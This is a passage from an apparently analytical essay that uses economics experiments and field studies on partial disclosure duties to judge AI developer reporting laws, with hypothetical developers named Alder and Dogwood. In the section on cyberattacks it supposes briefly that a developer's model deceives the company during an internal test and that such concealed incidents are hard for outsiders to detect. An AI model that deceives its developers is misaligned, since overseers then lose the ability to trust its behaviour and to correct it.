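The second is that the two senders' numbers were unrelated, and the receiver knew that both senders had one. A perfectly logical receiver would therefore have learned nothing about the silent sender from the other's disclosure. Sheth was testing the psychological idea that people think harder about a blank when they see it next to a disclosure. Sheth found no sign of this, but with only six sessions the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also did not test what happens when Alder's report reveals a flaw that Dogwood probably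 shares, or shows that Dogwood must have something to report.

Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that competition again increased disclosure, but buyers became more naive, which cancelled out the benefit. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change buyers' behaviour. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people who feel safer take less care. Customers who hear that AI developers must report accidents might likewise become less careful about all developers, including those the law doesn't cover. This is only an analogy, and buyers don't always become less sceptical. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, conclude that whether scepticism adjusts properly depends on the context, and that naivety may be less common when features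 of the real world prompt scrutiny.

### Disclosing without informing

Making everybody report doesn't solve the problem of naive audiences. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, required all senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders used complex reports more than half the time. This benefited senders because receivers systematically misread the complex reports. *Complex Disclosure* suggests that receivers may not have realised why a sender would choose complexity, or may have been overconfident about their ability to work through it.

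A law can require Alder to publish a safety framework but let Alder decide how readable to make it. The hospital might then know little more about Alder than about Dogwood. The hospital would also be wrong to favor Alder just because it published a long document.

When disclosure is voluntary, requiring clearer reports can lead to fewer of them. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, found that senders used vague messages to fool less sophisticated receivers. When the rules required precision, messages became easier to interpret, but senders who held certain numbers stopped disclosing. A government that set a strict format for voluntary reports might therefore get clearer reports from fewer unbound developers. A bound developer that obeyed the law wouldn't present this trade-off, since it couldn't respond by keeping quiet.

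Senders can also disclose one thing and leave out another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that receivers then need to consider why the sender chose to show what it did, and those who don't may be too trusting about what is missing. This resembles a coverage gap by event. Alder may report the accidents the law covers and say nothing about its near misses, and people who read the accident reports may not think to ask about near misses.

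### From students to the audience of an AI company

None of these experiments forces some senders to disclose while leaving others free to choose. One may exist elsewhere, but the well-known designs either let every sender choose or, as in *Complex Disclosure*, make every sender report. The closest is *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2014). In three of its seven treatments, only one of two competing firms could disclose what it knew about demand, and in the other four both could. Firms disclosed selectively in both cases, choosing the news that would make their rival compete less aggressively. But the second firm in those three treatments had no disclosure choice to make, so they can't show how a firm that is free to stay silent reacts to one that must disclose.

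The missing experiment would be cheap to run. An experimenter could take Sheth's three-person game, force one sender to reveal, and measure whether the free sender reveals more or less often than before. Telling only some receivers which sender had to reveal would test whether a public list of bound developers makes a difference. Giving the senders related numbers, and sometimes no number, would test the theories about shared flaws and lost excuses.

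So far, the guessing games suggest that a developer that is not required to report loses less by staying silent than the unravelling argument predicts. In theory, a silent sender loses 29 points, but in Sheth's one-sender game it gained about that many at the average guess. A competitor that discloses may take some of the silent developer's customers, but there is little evidence that the comparison makes the remaining customers more suspicious.

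It is hard to judge how far these results apply to AI. The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and none of them faced a regulator, a fine or a lawsuit. Sheth matched receivers with different senders each round to prevent reputation from affecting the results, whereas an AI developer deals with the same customers and journalists for years. Professional audiences may well be more sceptical. They can also ask follow-up questions or refuse to sign a contract until they have seen the logs, which receivers in the experiments could not do.

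Receivers who did better on Sheth's reasoning puzzles, however, weren't measurably more sceptical about silence. Those whose questionnaire answers showed a stronger tendency to return good or bad treatment in kind guessed lower, by about 0.6. Sheth had expected such people to guess low to punish senders for keeping quiet, so some of what looks like scepticism in these games may be annoyance.

The games also fit capability reports better than incident reports. Senders in the games could have disclosed, so receivers who guess too high about a blank message are making a mistake. But a developer with no accidents usually can't prove it, so even a perfectly sceptical hospital would have to allow that a silent developer may have had none.

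## Field studies: do firms outside a reporting duty say more or less?

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, are a rare case outside the laboratory where researchers can see what silent firms are withholding. The county inspects every restaurant twice a year without warning. From October 2011, the inspector began each visit by asking whether the county could grade the restaurant from A to D and post the grade online. If the manager declined, the county posted "not participating" instead. But it published the restaurant's violations either way, so Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, could work out the grade each silent restaurant would have received.

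Up to March 2013, managers agreed to a grade in 58 per cent of inspections. They agreed in 66 per cent of the inspections that qualified for an A, 49 per cent of those that qualified for a B, and 30 per cent of those that qualified for a C or D. Declining a grade was therefore a sign of worse results, but a weak one, because 49 per cent of the restaurants that declined would have received an A.

Some of this silence probably has ordinary causes. Declining was the default, the owner may have been out, and managers had to choose before they knew the result (though a restaurant with an A last time had a 73 per cent chance of another). It is harder to explain why restaurants with no violations posted their grades less often (about 60 per cent) than those that got an A despite one to three minor violations (about 67 per cent). Bederson and colleagues attribute this to *countersignalling*, in which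 the best firms rely on other evidence of their quality and set themselves apart by not showing a grade that middling firms are eager to show. Among restaurants with an A, those with better online reviews and better past inspections did post less often.

A respected AI developer might stay quiet for the same reason. But a restaurant's silence was fairly harmless because anyone could click through to its violations, whereas the public can't look up an AI developer's incident log.

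### German accounts before and after enforcement

Every restaurant in Maricopa had the same choice, but some disclosure laws bind only certain firms. The best evidence on the effects of such a law comes from Breuer and colleagues, who studied the accounts of private companies in Germany. German law requires a company to publish its accounts if its owners have limited liability, because creditors then have little claim on the owners' personal wealth. Firms with fully liable owners don't have to publish theirs.

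Germany has required some firms to publish their accounts since the 1980s, but for two decades only 5 to 10 per cent of them did. Local courts didn't look for offenders, and the fines were negligible. In 2007 Germany gave enforcement to the Ministry of Justice, opened a free electronic register and introduced escalating fines. Compliance rose above 90 per cent, and the accounts of more than 900,000 firms became public for the first time.

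Breuer and colleagues used the files of Creditreform, Germany's leading credit bureau, to see how firms not bound by the reporting duty fared. Businesses ask the bureau whether a customer or supplier is likely to pay its bills. It collects accounts from public registers and privately from firms, which is why it held so many before 2007. The figures below adjust for differences in firm size.

| Share of firms whose full accounts the bureau held | Accounts for 2000–2005 | Accounts for 2006–2011 | Relative change |
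|---|---|---|---|
| Bound firms (limited liability) | 41% | 70% | +68% |
| Unbound firms (unlimited liability) | 31% | 18% | −43% |

This comparison uses the unbound firms' own past to estimate what they would have done without the reform, so it fails if something else led them to publish fewer accounts at the same time. The timing makes this less likely. The two groups followed parallel trends before the reform. Accounts for 2006 came out only in late 2007, and the figure for unbound firms barely moved that year but fell noticeably afterwards. The financial crisis is unlikely to explain the fall, because the slump it caused in Germany was short and centred on 2009, while the fall in unbound firms' accounts began earlier and lasted.

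A second test compares local industries within the same years, which rules out any shock that hit a whole county or a whole industry. After the reform, the bureau was less likely to hold a firm's accounts if a larger share of the firms around it were bound. Raising that share from zero to 100 per cent lowered the probability by about 10 percentage points. At the average share of 40 per cent, the effect is about 4 points, but the total fall for unbound firms was nearly 14. The rest could come from spillovers across whole industries, which this test can't detect, or from some other change around 2007.

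Some unbound firms may also have remained willing to hand over their accounts but stopped being asked for them. The bureau estimates a firm's missing sales, assets and number of employees from other firms in its industry, so once it could download hundreds of thousands of accounts, it had less reason to pursue firms that published nothing.

### Firms on either side of a size threshold

To find out what firms chose to publish, Breuer and colleagues used a second gap in the same law. A limited-liability company counted as "medium" if it exceeded at least two of three limits for two years running: €4.84 million in assets, €9.68 million in sales and 50 employees. Medium companies had to publish audited accounts with an income statement, a detailed balance sheet and a management report. Small companies had to publish only a condensed, unaudited balance sheet with short notes. A company just under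 the limits therefore had to publish far less than one only slightly larger. Many such companies volunteered more than the minimum, and 42 per cent of small firms around the assets limit disclosed their sales.

No data exist on what these companies would have published without the rule for medium firms, so the study estimated it from much larger companies, with assets of around €66 million. It assumed that neither their own legal minimum nor the medium firms' accounts affected how much these larger companies published. Their filings ran to about 19,000 characters and got about 52 clicks on the official website, or 365 characters per click. If a smaller company's filing got 22 clicks, the study predicted it would voluntarily publish 22 × 365 = 8,030 characters.

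| At the threshold | Predicted characters | Actual difference | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium firms (bound) | 13,002 | +8,440 | +65% |
| Small firms (nearly unbound) | 10,161 | −3,579 | −35% |

Dividing one percentage by the other gives an elasticity of about −0.5, so if bound firms disclose 10 per cent more, unbound firms disclose about 5 per cent less. The credit bureau's figures give −0.64. The two estimates are close but hard to compare, because one is based on the share of firms with accounts on file and the other on the length of a document. A more flexible version of the second calculation puts the small firms' shortfall at 46 per cent, though the character counts printed with it imply 39 per cent.

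Measured in characters, one medium firm's extra text offsets the loss from about 2.4 small firms. Whether the rule increased the total text published near the threshold therefore depends on how many firms were on each side of it.

The figure of 365 is the weakest part of this estimate, because if small companies naturally write less for each reader than large ones do, it overstates the shortfall. Restricting the comparison group to companies in the "large" legal category lowers the figure to 330, which would cut the shortfall to about 28 per cent. The figure would have to be about 236 for the shortfall to disappear. Text length is also a crude measure of information, since a company can fill pages with standard phrases.

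Breuer and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the shortfall arises mainly because companies with something to hide stayed below the threshold on purpose. The shortfall appears even in companies with assets of only about €1.2 million, which are far too small to be avoiding a limit of €4.84 million. The gap between small and medium firms is also widest in local markets with many medium firms, where competitors already know each other well and secrecy is worth less.

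### Larger effects among similar firms

If unbound firms were free-riding on their rivals' accounts, as Admati and Pfleiderer's model predicts, the effect should be larger where one firm's accounts reveal more about another. Breuer and colleagues measured this link by how closely the assets of firms in an industry grew and shrank together. The gap between small and medium firms was wider in the quarter of industries where the link was closest. It was also wider where more medium firms were nearby, and where the law had pushed those firms further above their predicted disclosure.

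These comparisons don't depend on the figure of 365, because it cancels out in the difference between medium and small firms. But a gap can widen because bound firms say more or because unbound firms say less. It helps that small firms' own choices show the same pattern. In the places where the theory predicts more free-riding, they published later than medium firms and were less likely to reveal their sales.

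The study then repeated its tests at two other size limits, where no effect was expected. At the lower limit, the law effectively bound firms on both sides, and no free-riding appeared. At the higher limit, firms on both sides mostly published more than the law required anyway, and the results were mixed. The gap grew slightly with the number of large firms nearby, contrary to expectation, but firms below the limit clearly cut back only where the law had forced their larger neighbours to disclose more. That last result fits the theory well, since smaller firms have no new information to rely on if the law doesn't change what larger firms publish.

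Breuer and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Baginski and Hinson in which the process ran in reverse. When some companies stopped issuing profit forecasts, their peers started.

### When rivals' disclosure makes firms say more

American rules on company earnings also set stricter deadlines for some companies than for others. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives companies 45 days to file a quarterly report and 90 days to file an annual one if their publicly traded shares are worth less than $75 million. Larger companies get 40 days for quarterly reports and 60 or 75 for annual ones. *Peer effects may influence early disclosures for businesses* (2023) describes Phong Truong's study of all listed American companies from 2007 to 2016, which used competitors' legal deadlines to isolate their influence on when a company announced its earnings. Companies announced earlier when their competitors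 did, because those that announce late lose investors' attention. The tighter deadline for large companies therefore put pressure on small ones too, although the rules were meant to spare them, and rushing increased their audit fees.

This is a limited case of crowding in under a partial rule, because the small companies had to report their earnings anyway and the pressure changed only when they reported.

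Seo (2021), in *Peer effects in corporate disclosure decisions*, studied press releases, regulatory filings and managers' forecasts, and found that companies disclose more when others in their industry do. The effect was stronger for companies that depended more on outside finance and for those less certain about their rivals' behaviour. Seo suggests that rivals' disclosures make a manager's own information more precise by reducing this uncertainty. Seo also suggests that they make silence more damaging to a company that needs investors.

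Companies in the same industry may disclose at the same time only because the same events affect them. Lin, Mao and Wang, in *Institutional Ownership, Peer Pressure and Voluntary Disclosures*, address this problem by using the cutoff between two stock-market indexes. The Russell 1000 contains the thousand largest American companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next two thousand. A company that just misses the Russell 1000 is among the largest in the Russell 2000, so index funds buy many more of its shares than those of a slightly larger company at the bottom of the Russell 1000. For companies near the cutoff, which index they fall into is close to chance.

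Earlier research had found that these extra fund holdings lead a company to disclose more. Lin and colleagues found that its competitors also became more likely to issue forecasts and issued them more often. Competitors that needed outside capital reacted most. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a plain correlation, but the competitors were reacting to a rival that had become more attractive to investors, only partly because it disclosed more.

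### One Chinese reform, two responses

China provides a closer match to a partial reporting law. In 2019 it launched a new system for listing companies, first on a new stock exchange board called STAR and later on another board, ChiNext. Companies that list under the new system must describe their innovations in detail in their prospectus for investors, while companies already listed under the old system have no such duty.

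In *Peer Effect on Corporate Innovation Disclosure*, Lin and Zhang found that companies outside the reporting duty responded by disclosing significantly more about their own innovations. The increase was larger in industries with fiercer competition and more innovative newcomers. But they also found evidence that weaker innovators withheld information, presumably because a detailed comparison would have embarrassed them.

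Liu, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Peer effects of corporate disclosures*, studied the same reform and found that companies' earnings forecasts became less precise when their newly listed peers disclosed more. A manager might, for instance, forecast a wider range than before. This effect, too, was stronger under competitive pressure, and among riskier companies. The reform therefore seems to have led companies it did not bind to disclose more about their inventions but forecast their profits less precisely.

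The reform created new listed companies as well as new prospectuses, which is a problem for both studies. Established companies may have advertised their research and become more cautious about their profits because well-financed rivals had arrived, rather than because of the prospectuses.

### Drug companies and their rivals' trials

Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of most later-stage drug trials to post results on a public website within a year of finishing. The penalty can reach $10,000 a day, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored*. But the authorities levied no fines in the first seven years, according to Capkun and Wang's *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, so disclosure was in practice voluntary. The paper cites an estimate that as many as 83 per cent of trials missed the deadline.

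*Do firms respond to peer disclosures?* (Capkun, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses this period to study how drug companies react to one another. A company was less likely to post its own results if its peers had posted results from more trials on closely related questions. An earlier version of the paper also found that the companies that did post were more likely to be late. The effect is weaker but persists when companies are allowed up to five years to post.

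Capkun and Wang's explanation resembles free-riding. When investors know little about a type of treatment, a company may publish its results to stop them undervaluing it. Once investors have learned the basics from its peers' results, the company gains less by publishing but still gives its findings away to competitors. The effect was stronger where more trials were competing and weaker where the company's research was further along than its peers'.

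It was also weaker when the peers' results were bad news for the company, judging by its share price. That fits the theory that bad public news lowers the value of staying silent, but it doesn't mean that bad news made companies publish more than they otherwise would have.

The companies abandoned more trials when peers published and may not have bothered to write them up, but Capkun and colleagues ran further tests and concluded that this didn't explain the result. Crowded fields might also produce both many published trials and strong reasons for secrecy, and this possibility is harder to exclude. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that drug companies in more competitive markets published fewer trial results, and that they did so to protect what they knew.

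A rule can still change this behaviour. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found that a 2017 amendment to the American rules led companies to post more results, and to post them sooner after finishing a trial. But trials also took longer to finish, possibly because companies slow down when they expect to learn from rivals' results.

### Why the studies disagree

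| Setting | Did a law bind the other firms? | What firms chose to disclose | Main audience | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German private companies | Yes | Annual accounts | Lenders, credit bureaus, trading partners | Less |
| American earnings dates | Yes, with tighter deadlines | Timing of a compulsory report | Investors | Earlier |
| American company news and forecasts | Not specifically | Forecasts and announcements | Investors | More |
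| Chinese innovation | Yes | Research and inventions | Investors | More, but less from weak innovators |
| Chinese profits | Yes | Earnings forecasts | Investors | Less precise |
| American drug trials | On paper only | Trial results | Investors, doctors, rivals | Less |

Strong competition increased disclosure about innovation in China and reduced disclosure of drug trials in America. The effect seems to depend on what the firms were competing for. A company competing for investors' money has to be noticed, so it publishes more when a rival does. A drug company trying to reach the market first has more to lose if rivals learn from what it discloses.

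The audience matters because some readers can use information about a similar firm instead. A credit bureau needs only a reasonable estimate of whether a small builder will pay its bills, and other builders' accounts help it make one. But an investor choosing between two technology companies wants to know how they differ, which requires information about both.

This account fits the evidence, but three explanations (the content, the audience and the kind of competition) could fit almost any six results, so the fit is weak support. The two Chinese studies come closest to a proper test, because they hold the country and the reform fixed and vary the type of disclosure.

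### Which of these resembles an AI report?

The German accounts are the best evidence on partial duties in general, but they are a poor match for AI. The average small company's filing attracted eight clicks. Hardly anyone cared about that particular company, and a rough guess based on its neighbours was good enough. The leading AI developers are few and closely watched, and a hospital that wants to know whether Dogwood's agent is safe can't learn much from the average of Dogwood's competitors. The elasticity of −0.5 therefore shouldn't be applied to these developers.

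In a capability report, high scores on coding or mathematics tests are like the Chinese companies' innovations, since they attract customers and investors and a developer looks weak without them. If a law makes Alder publish its scores, Dogwood will probably publish its own, unless they are embarrassing. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more like drug trials, since they are expensive and rivals can learn from a detailed account. Dogwood may well rely on Alder's report of these tests, as in the free-riding model. An unbound developer could therefore publish more about how capable its model is and less about how dangerous it might be, and a researcher who only counted pages might see no change.

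None of these studies is a good guide to incident reports. A company always has accounts, and it normally registers a drug trial publicly, so outsiders can count the missing results, which is how the 83 per cent figure is known. Nobody registers an accident in advance, and a company attracts no investors by matching a rival's accident report. The most relevant finding is probably that drug companies cut back disclosure less when their peers' news was bad, but that is weak evidence of what Dogwood would do after Alder admitted to a break-in.

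The German credit bureau may be more instructive here than the German firms. The bureau appears to have worked through the reports that arrived automatically and asked for less information from firms that had no duty to report. Officials who receive Alder's confidential reports could use them to question Dogwood, but they could also do as the bureau did.

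## Field evidence on firms that avoid a duty or hide what it covers

Germany's lighter rules for small companies gave companies approaching the size limit a reason to stop growing, or at least to look smaller at the end of the year. Either response would be *avoidance*, which means lawfully arranging a firm's size, classification or location so that a duty doesn't apply. *Concealment* means deliberately withholding known information, which is lawful unless the firm has a duty to disclose it.

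Researchers can detect avoidance in ordinary company data because more firms than expected fall just below the threshold for the duty. They usually learn that a firm hid something only when the concealment fails.

### Staying just below the limit

In *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018) looked for avoidance among private companies in 12 countries between 2003 and 2011. All 12 countries had three size limits like Germany's, and a company usually moved up a class only after exceeding two of them. In five of the countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, only companies above the limits had to publish an income statement, which shows a company's profit.

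A company has several lawful ways to shrink. It can sell its unpaid invoices at a discount and use the cash to pay off debt, which reduces its total assets. It can pay overtime instead of hiring, or outsource its payroll. It can also split in two, which works best but costs a German firm more than €20,000 in fees alone.

Bernard and colleagues compared the number of firms up to 2 per cent below a limit with the number up to 2 per cent above it. Without avoidance, the two numbers should be nearly equal. Where crossing the assets limit meant publishing an income statement, about eight in 100 firms that would otherwise have been just above the limit shrank to get under it, leaving roughly 108 firms below for every 92 above. Where crossing it meant paying for an audit, about four in 100 shrank.

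Governments raised the limits several times, and the British gap moved with them, which suggests that the limits caused these gaps. After April 2009, when the British assets limit rose from £2.8 million to £3.26 million, firms no longer clustered below the old figure. Italy, where crossing the limit added very little to a company's duties, had no gap.

The 8 per cent figure is probably too low. About two-thirds of the firms just above the assets limit still didn't publish an income statement, which suggests they were below the other two limits and had no reason to shrink. If only the remaining third had a reason, at least 24 per cent of them shrank.

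Some firms shrank by more than 2 per cent, so Bernard and colleagues also estimated the average reduction, which was about 6.5 per cent of assets. A British company with £2,982,000 of assets in 2006 could have got under the limit by selling £182,000 of invoices. At a typical discount of 3 to 4 per cent, this would have cost £5,460 to £7,280, or 7 to 9 per cent of the median income of firms that size.

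Bernard and colleagues think firms paid this much mainly to keep information from competitors. Firms already had to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities, so publishing them cost almost nothing extra, and banks could get the accounts privately. The timing supports this explanation. Until 2007, seeing a company's accounts in many of these countries required a visit to a local registry. A European directive then put the filings online, and firms clustered significantly below the income-statement limits only after that change. They clustered below the audit limits both before and after 2007.

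Firms also cared about which document they had to publish. Having to add a cash-flow statement or longer notes caused little or no clustering below the limit. Among British firms near the limit, those that had been growing fast or had more long-term debt were more likely to be just below it. These firms have the most to fear from well-informed rivals.

Breuer and colleagues doubted that avoidance explained the shortfall in small German firms' disclosure. The two studies are compatible because avoidance affects companies within a few per cent of a limit, while the shortfall extended far below it. So even if a regulator stopped all avoidance, exempt firms could still publish less because they rely on what their rivals disclose.

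Some of the clustering may also result from unlawful reporting. A company that leaves £182,000 of assets out of its books reports the same asset total as one that sells £182,000 of invoices, and researchers can't distinguish the two from the data. Bernard and colleagues think false accounts are uncommon, because tax authorities check the same figures and German law allows up to three years in prison for false reporting.

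### Leaving the market that requires disclosure

Firms can also avoid a duty by moving to where it doesn't apply. In the 1990s the OTC Bulletin Board, an American system for quoting the shares of small companies, accepted companies that filed no reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Officials worried about fraud, and a new rule in January 1999 required every company on the board to file. Companies already on the board had to comply in stages between July 1999 and June 2000, and those that didn't file were removed. The SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) explains that their shares could still be quoted elsewhere, for example on a less regulated system called the Pink Sheets.

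*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) studied what happened to the companies that left the board and those that stayed. According to a Knowledge at Wharton article on an early version of the research, the board had 5,613 companies subject to the phase-in at the start of 1999 and only 1,920 of them by June 2001. About three-quarters of the companies that had not previously filed left rather than start filing. The Pink Sheets grew from about 3,000 securities to more than 6,000.

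Companies that left for the Pink Sheets ended up with shares that were harder to trade and worth less. That so many accepted this suggests that filing would have been even worse for them. Some may have had something to hide, but a very small company might also have found the paperwork too expensive, and a company's departure alone doesn't show which reason it had.

The rule also affected companies that already filed with the SEC and so had nothing new to do. Bushee and Leuz found that these companies' share prices rose around the rule's announcements and that their shares became permanently easier to trade. One likely reason is that the board had previously listed both filing and non-filing companies, so a place on it showed that a company filed only after the rule took effect. A public list would similarly show which AI developers must report.

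The estimate for these companies depends on a comparison with small NASDAQ companies, which different events may have affected in the same years. Shares of the companies that began filing because of the rule became easier to trade, but their prices fell around the announcements, so investors apparently expected the duty to cost these companies more than it brought them.

The rule had two opposite effects on overall disclosure. About a quarter of the non-filing companies began to report, and the rest moved to a market where nobody expected them to. A researcher who studied only the companies still on the board in 2001 would have found that all of them reported and concluded that the rule had worked perfectly.

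### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

A company that suffers a cyberattack usually knows about it before its investors do. SEC guidance says listed companies must disclose attacks that do material damage, but each company judges for itself what is material. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected data on 276 attacks against 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015.

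An attack counted as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then revealed it. Target, an American retailer, lost the details of 40 million payment cards in November 2013 and told its shareholders three weeks later, after others had discovered the theft. In a third group of cases, the company said after the discovery that the attack was immaterial, or did not respond to reports of a minor attack.

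| | Company disclosed the attack | Company withheld it and outsiders revealed it | Company treated it as immaterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
| Share price after three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Analysts following the company | 14 | 10 | 19 |

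After a month, companies that had withheld an attack had lost about five times as much of their value, relative to the market, as companies that had disclosed one. Only the price changes for withheld attacks are statistically distinguishable from zero.

Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones, as the Dye model predicts. Companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts watching them and more known weaknesses in their financial controls. Companies withheld 33 per cent of attacks where top managers held a lot of shares and options, compared with 23 per cent where they held less.

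However, the larger price fall may have happened because the attack was worse or because investors were punishing the company for hiding it. Only 38 companies published a figure for the damage. Among these, after allowing for the damage, withholding was associated with an extra fall of about 2.3 per cent over three days, but the estimate is imprecise. After 30 days, the extra fall was no longer statistically significant.

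A second test compared companies by state of incorporation, because some American states require companies to report certain breaches to the state's attorney general. Companies incorporated in those states withheld about 12 per cent of attacks, compared with 19 per cent for companies incorporated elsewhere. This is some evidence that a legal duty reduces concealment, but the sample included only 51 attacks on companies in the stricter states. Breach laws also generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated, so many of the other companies probably had the same duty. Amir and colleagues also used the state of incorporation to isolate the effect of withholding on share prices. They estimated an implausible gain of 20 per cent over three days, which suggests that the method can't separate the two causes here.

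They also estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a 40 per cent chance that one has happened. In the Dye model, a manager is indifferent when the loss from disclosing equals the average hidden loss multiplied by the chance that the company is hiding one. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cut-off, the cut-off is twice their average:

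2 × 0.72 ÷ 3.56 = 0.40.

The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 0.72, which could easily be zero. Using the companies' own damage figures instead gives 69 per cent.

### The attacks nobody found

The 47 withheld attacks that became public may differ from those that never did. Outsiders are more likely to notice a severe attack, for instance because thieves start using the stolen cards. This alone could make it look as if companies mainly hide severe attacks.

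Suppose there are 100 mild attacks and 100 severe ones, and companies hide half of each. Outsiders then discover 5 of the hidden mild attacks and 25 of the hidden severe ones.

| | Mild | Severe | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Companies hide, outsiders discover | 5 | 25 | 83% |
| Companies hide, nobody discovers | 45 | 25 | 36% |

A researcher would see only the first two rows. The hidden attacks would look much worse than the disclosed ones, even though companies in this example ignore severity when deciding what to hide. The researcher would also count 30 hidden attacks out of 130, or 23 per cent, when the true share is half. Of the 190 disclosed or withheld attacks in the real data, companies withheld 47, or 25 per cent, which is an equally poor measure of how often companies hide attacks.

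Amir and colleagues tried to correct for this with industry-level data from the telecommunications company Verizon, which counts breaches without naming most of the victims. In the information industry, about 38 per cent of breaches were publicly known, roughly eight times the average for all industries. The correction hardly changed their results, but it accounts only for differences between industries. The problem in the example comes from differences between mild and severe attacks within an industry.

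The study therefore shows that some listed companies knew about serious attacks and said nothing until others exposed them, but it can't show how many more kept quiet and were never exposed. Concealed AI accidents are probably even harder to detect. Stolen card details eventually lead to charges on somebody's bank statement, but if Alder's model deceives the company in an internal test, no outsider loses anything or has a reason to look.

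### Self-driving cars and driver assistance

Makers of self-driving cars have been subject to partial reporting rules for about a decade, so they are the closest AI precedent. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with a permit for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to file annual *disengagement reports*, which listed the times when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Waymo and Cruise, which both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, filed them.

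The duty did not cover driver assistance, systems that steer and brake but need constant human supervision. Tesla held a testing permit, but it told the DMV that its Full Self-Driving software was driver assistance, even when the software drove on city streets. In most years Tesla therefore reported no autonomous testing in California, regardless of how far its customers drove with the software on.

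Uber tried a similar argument in December 2016, when it started carrying passengers in San Francisco without a permit. It said it didn't need one because its cars always had an employee ready to take over. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require such reports.

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if a self-driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds before the impact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only consequence is that a car needs towing. Companies must still report such crashes for self-driving systems.

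The order applies only to crashes a company knows about, and some companies learn of a much larger share of their crashes than others. NHTSA's first figures, published in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically after many crashes. A maker whose cars send nothing may hear about a crash only if the owner complains or a lawyer writes. If two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 80 while the other learns of ten, the first will look eight times as dangerous even if both obey the order. Tesla also had many more cars with driver assistance on the road than most rivals, and NHTSA warned readers not to use the figures to compare manufacturers.

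Even Tesla missed many crashes involving its Autopilot system. When NHTSA closed an investigation of the system in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag going off.

Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem, because California's reporting deadlines for AI developers also start when a developer discovers an incident. An official who treated the number of reports as a measure of danger would give developers a reason to keep fewer logs.

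### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's reports to NHTSA described the collision and omitted the dragging. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

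| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Penalty of $1.5 million and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement |

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. But Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

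The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits mattered much more. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition. Whether a company gains by hiding an accident may therefore depend less on the fine than on whether an authority can stop the company from operating. The DMV had that power over Cruise, whereas SB 53 provides for fines but no permit that California could take away from Alder.

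Cruise also filed its reports, so anyone measuring compliance by counting reports would have counted it as compliant. Officials discovered the concealment because several agencies were investigating the same crash and there was a video. In California, an AI developer sends its incident report to a single office, which may have nothing to compare it with.

### Could AI developers stay below the thresholds?

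A developer could in principle stay just below either threshold in the American state laws, 10^26 operations or $500 million of revenue.

Staying below the revenue threshold looks unattractive. A European firm that gave up 6.5 per cent of its assets could stay small for years, but a company that doubles its revenue every year grows by 6.5 per cent in about a month. To stay at $500 million for one more year, it would have to turn away half its potential revenue. Splitting the company wouldn't help, because California counts affiliates' revenue. A company that stayed below the threshold would still have to report incidents, as Birch does.

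The computing threshold would be easier to avoid, at least once. Suppose Dogwood plans to train its next model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations. It could cut the training run by 6 per cent and stay outside the law's scope, losing very little performance. It couldn't make up the difference by fine-tuning the model, because California counts fine-tuning too. But it could let the model do more computing each time it answers a question, which isn't training. This would work until Dogwood wanted a model several times larger.

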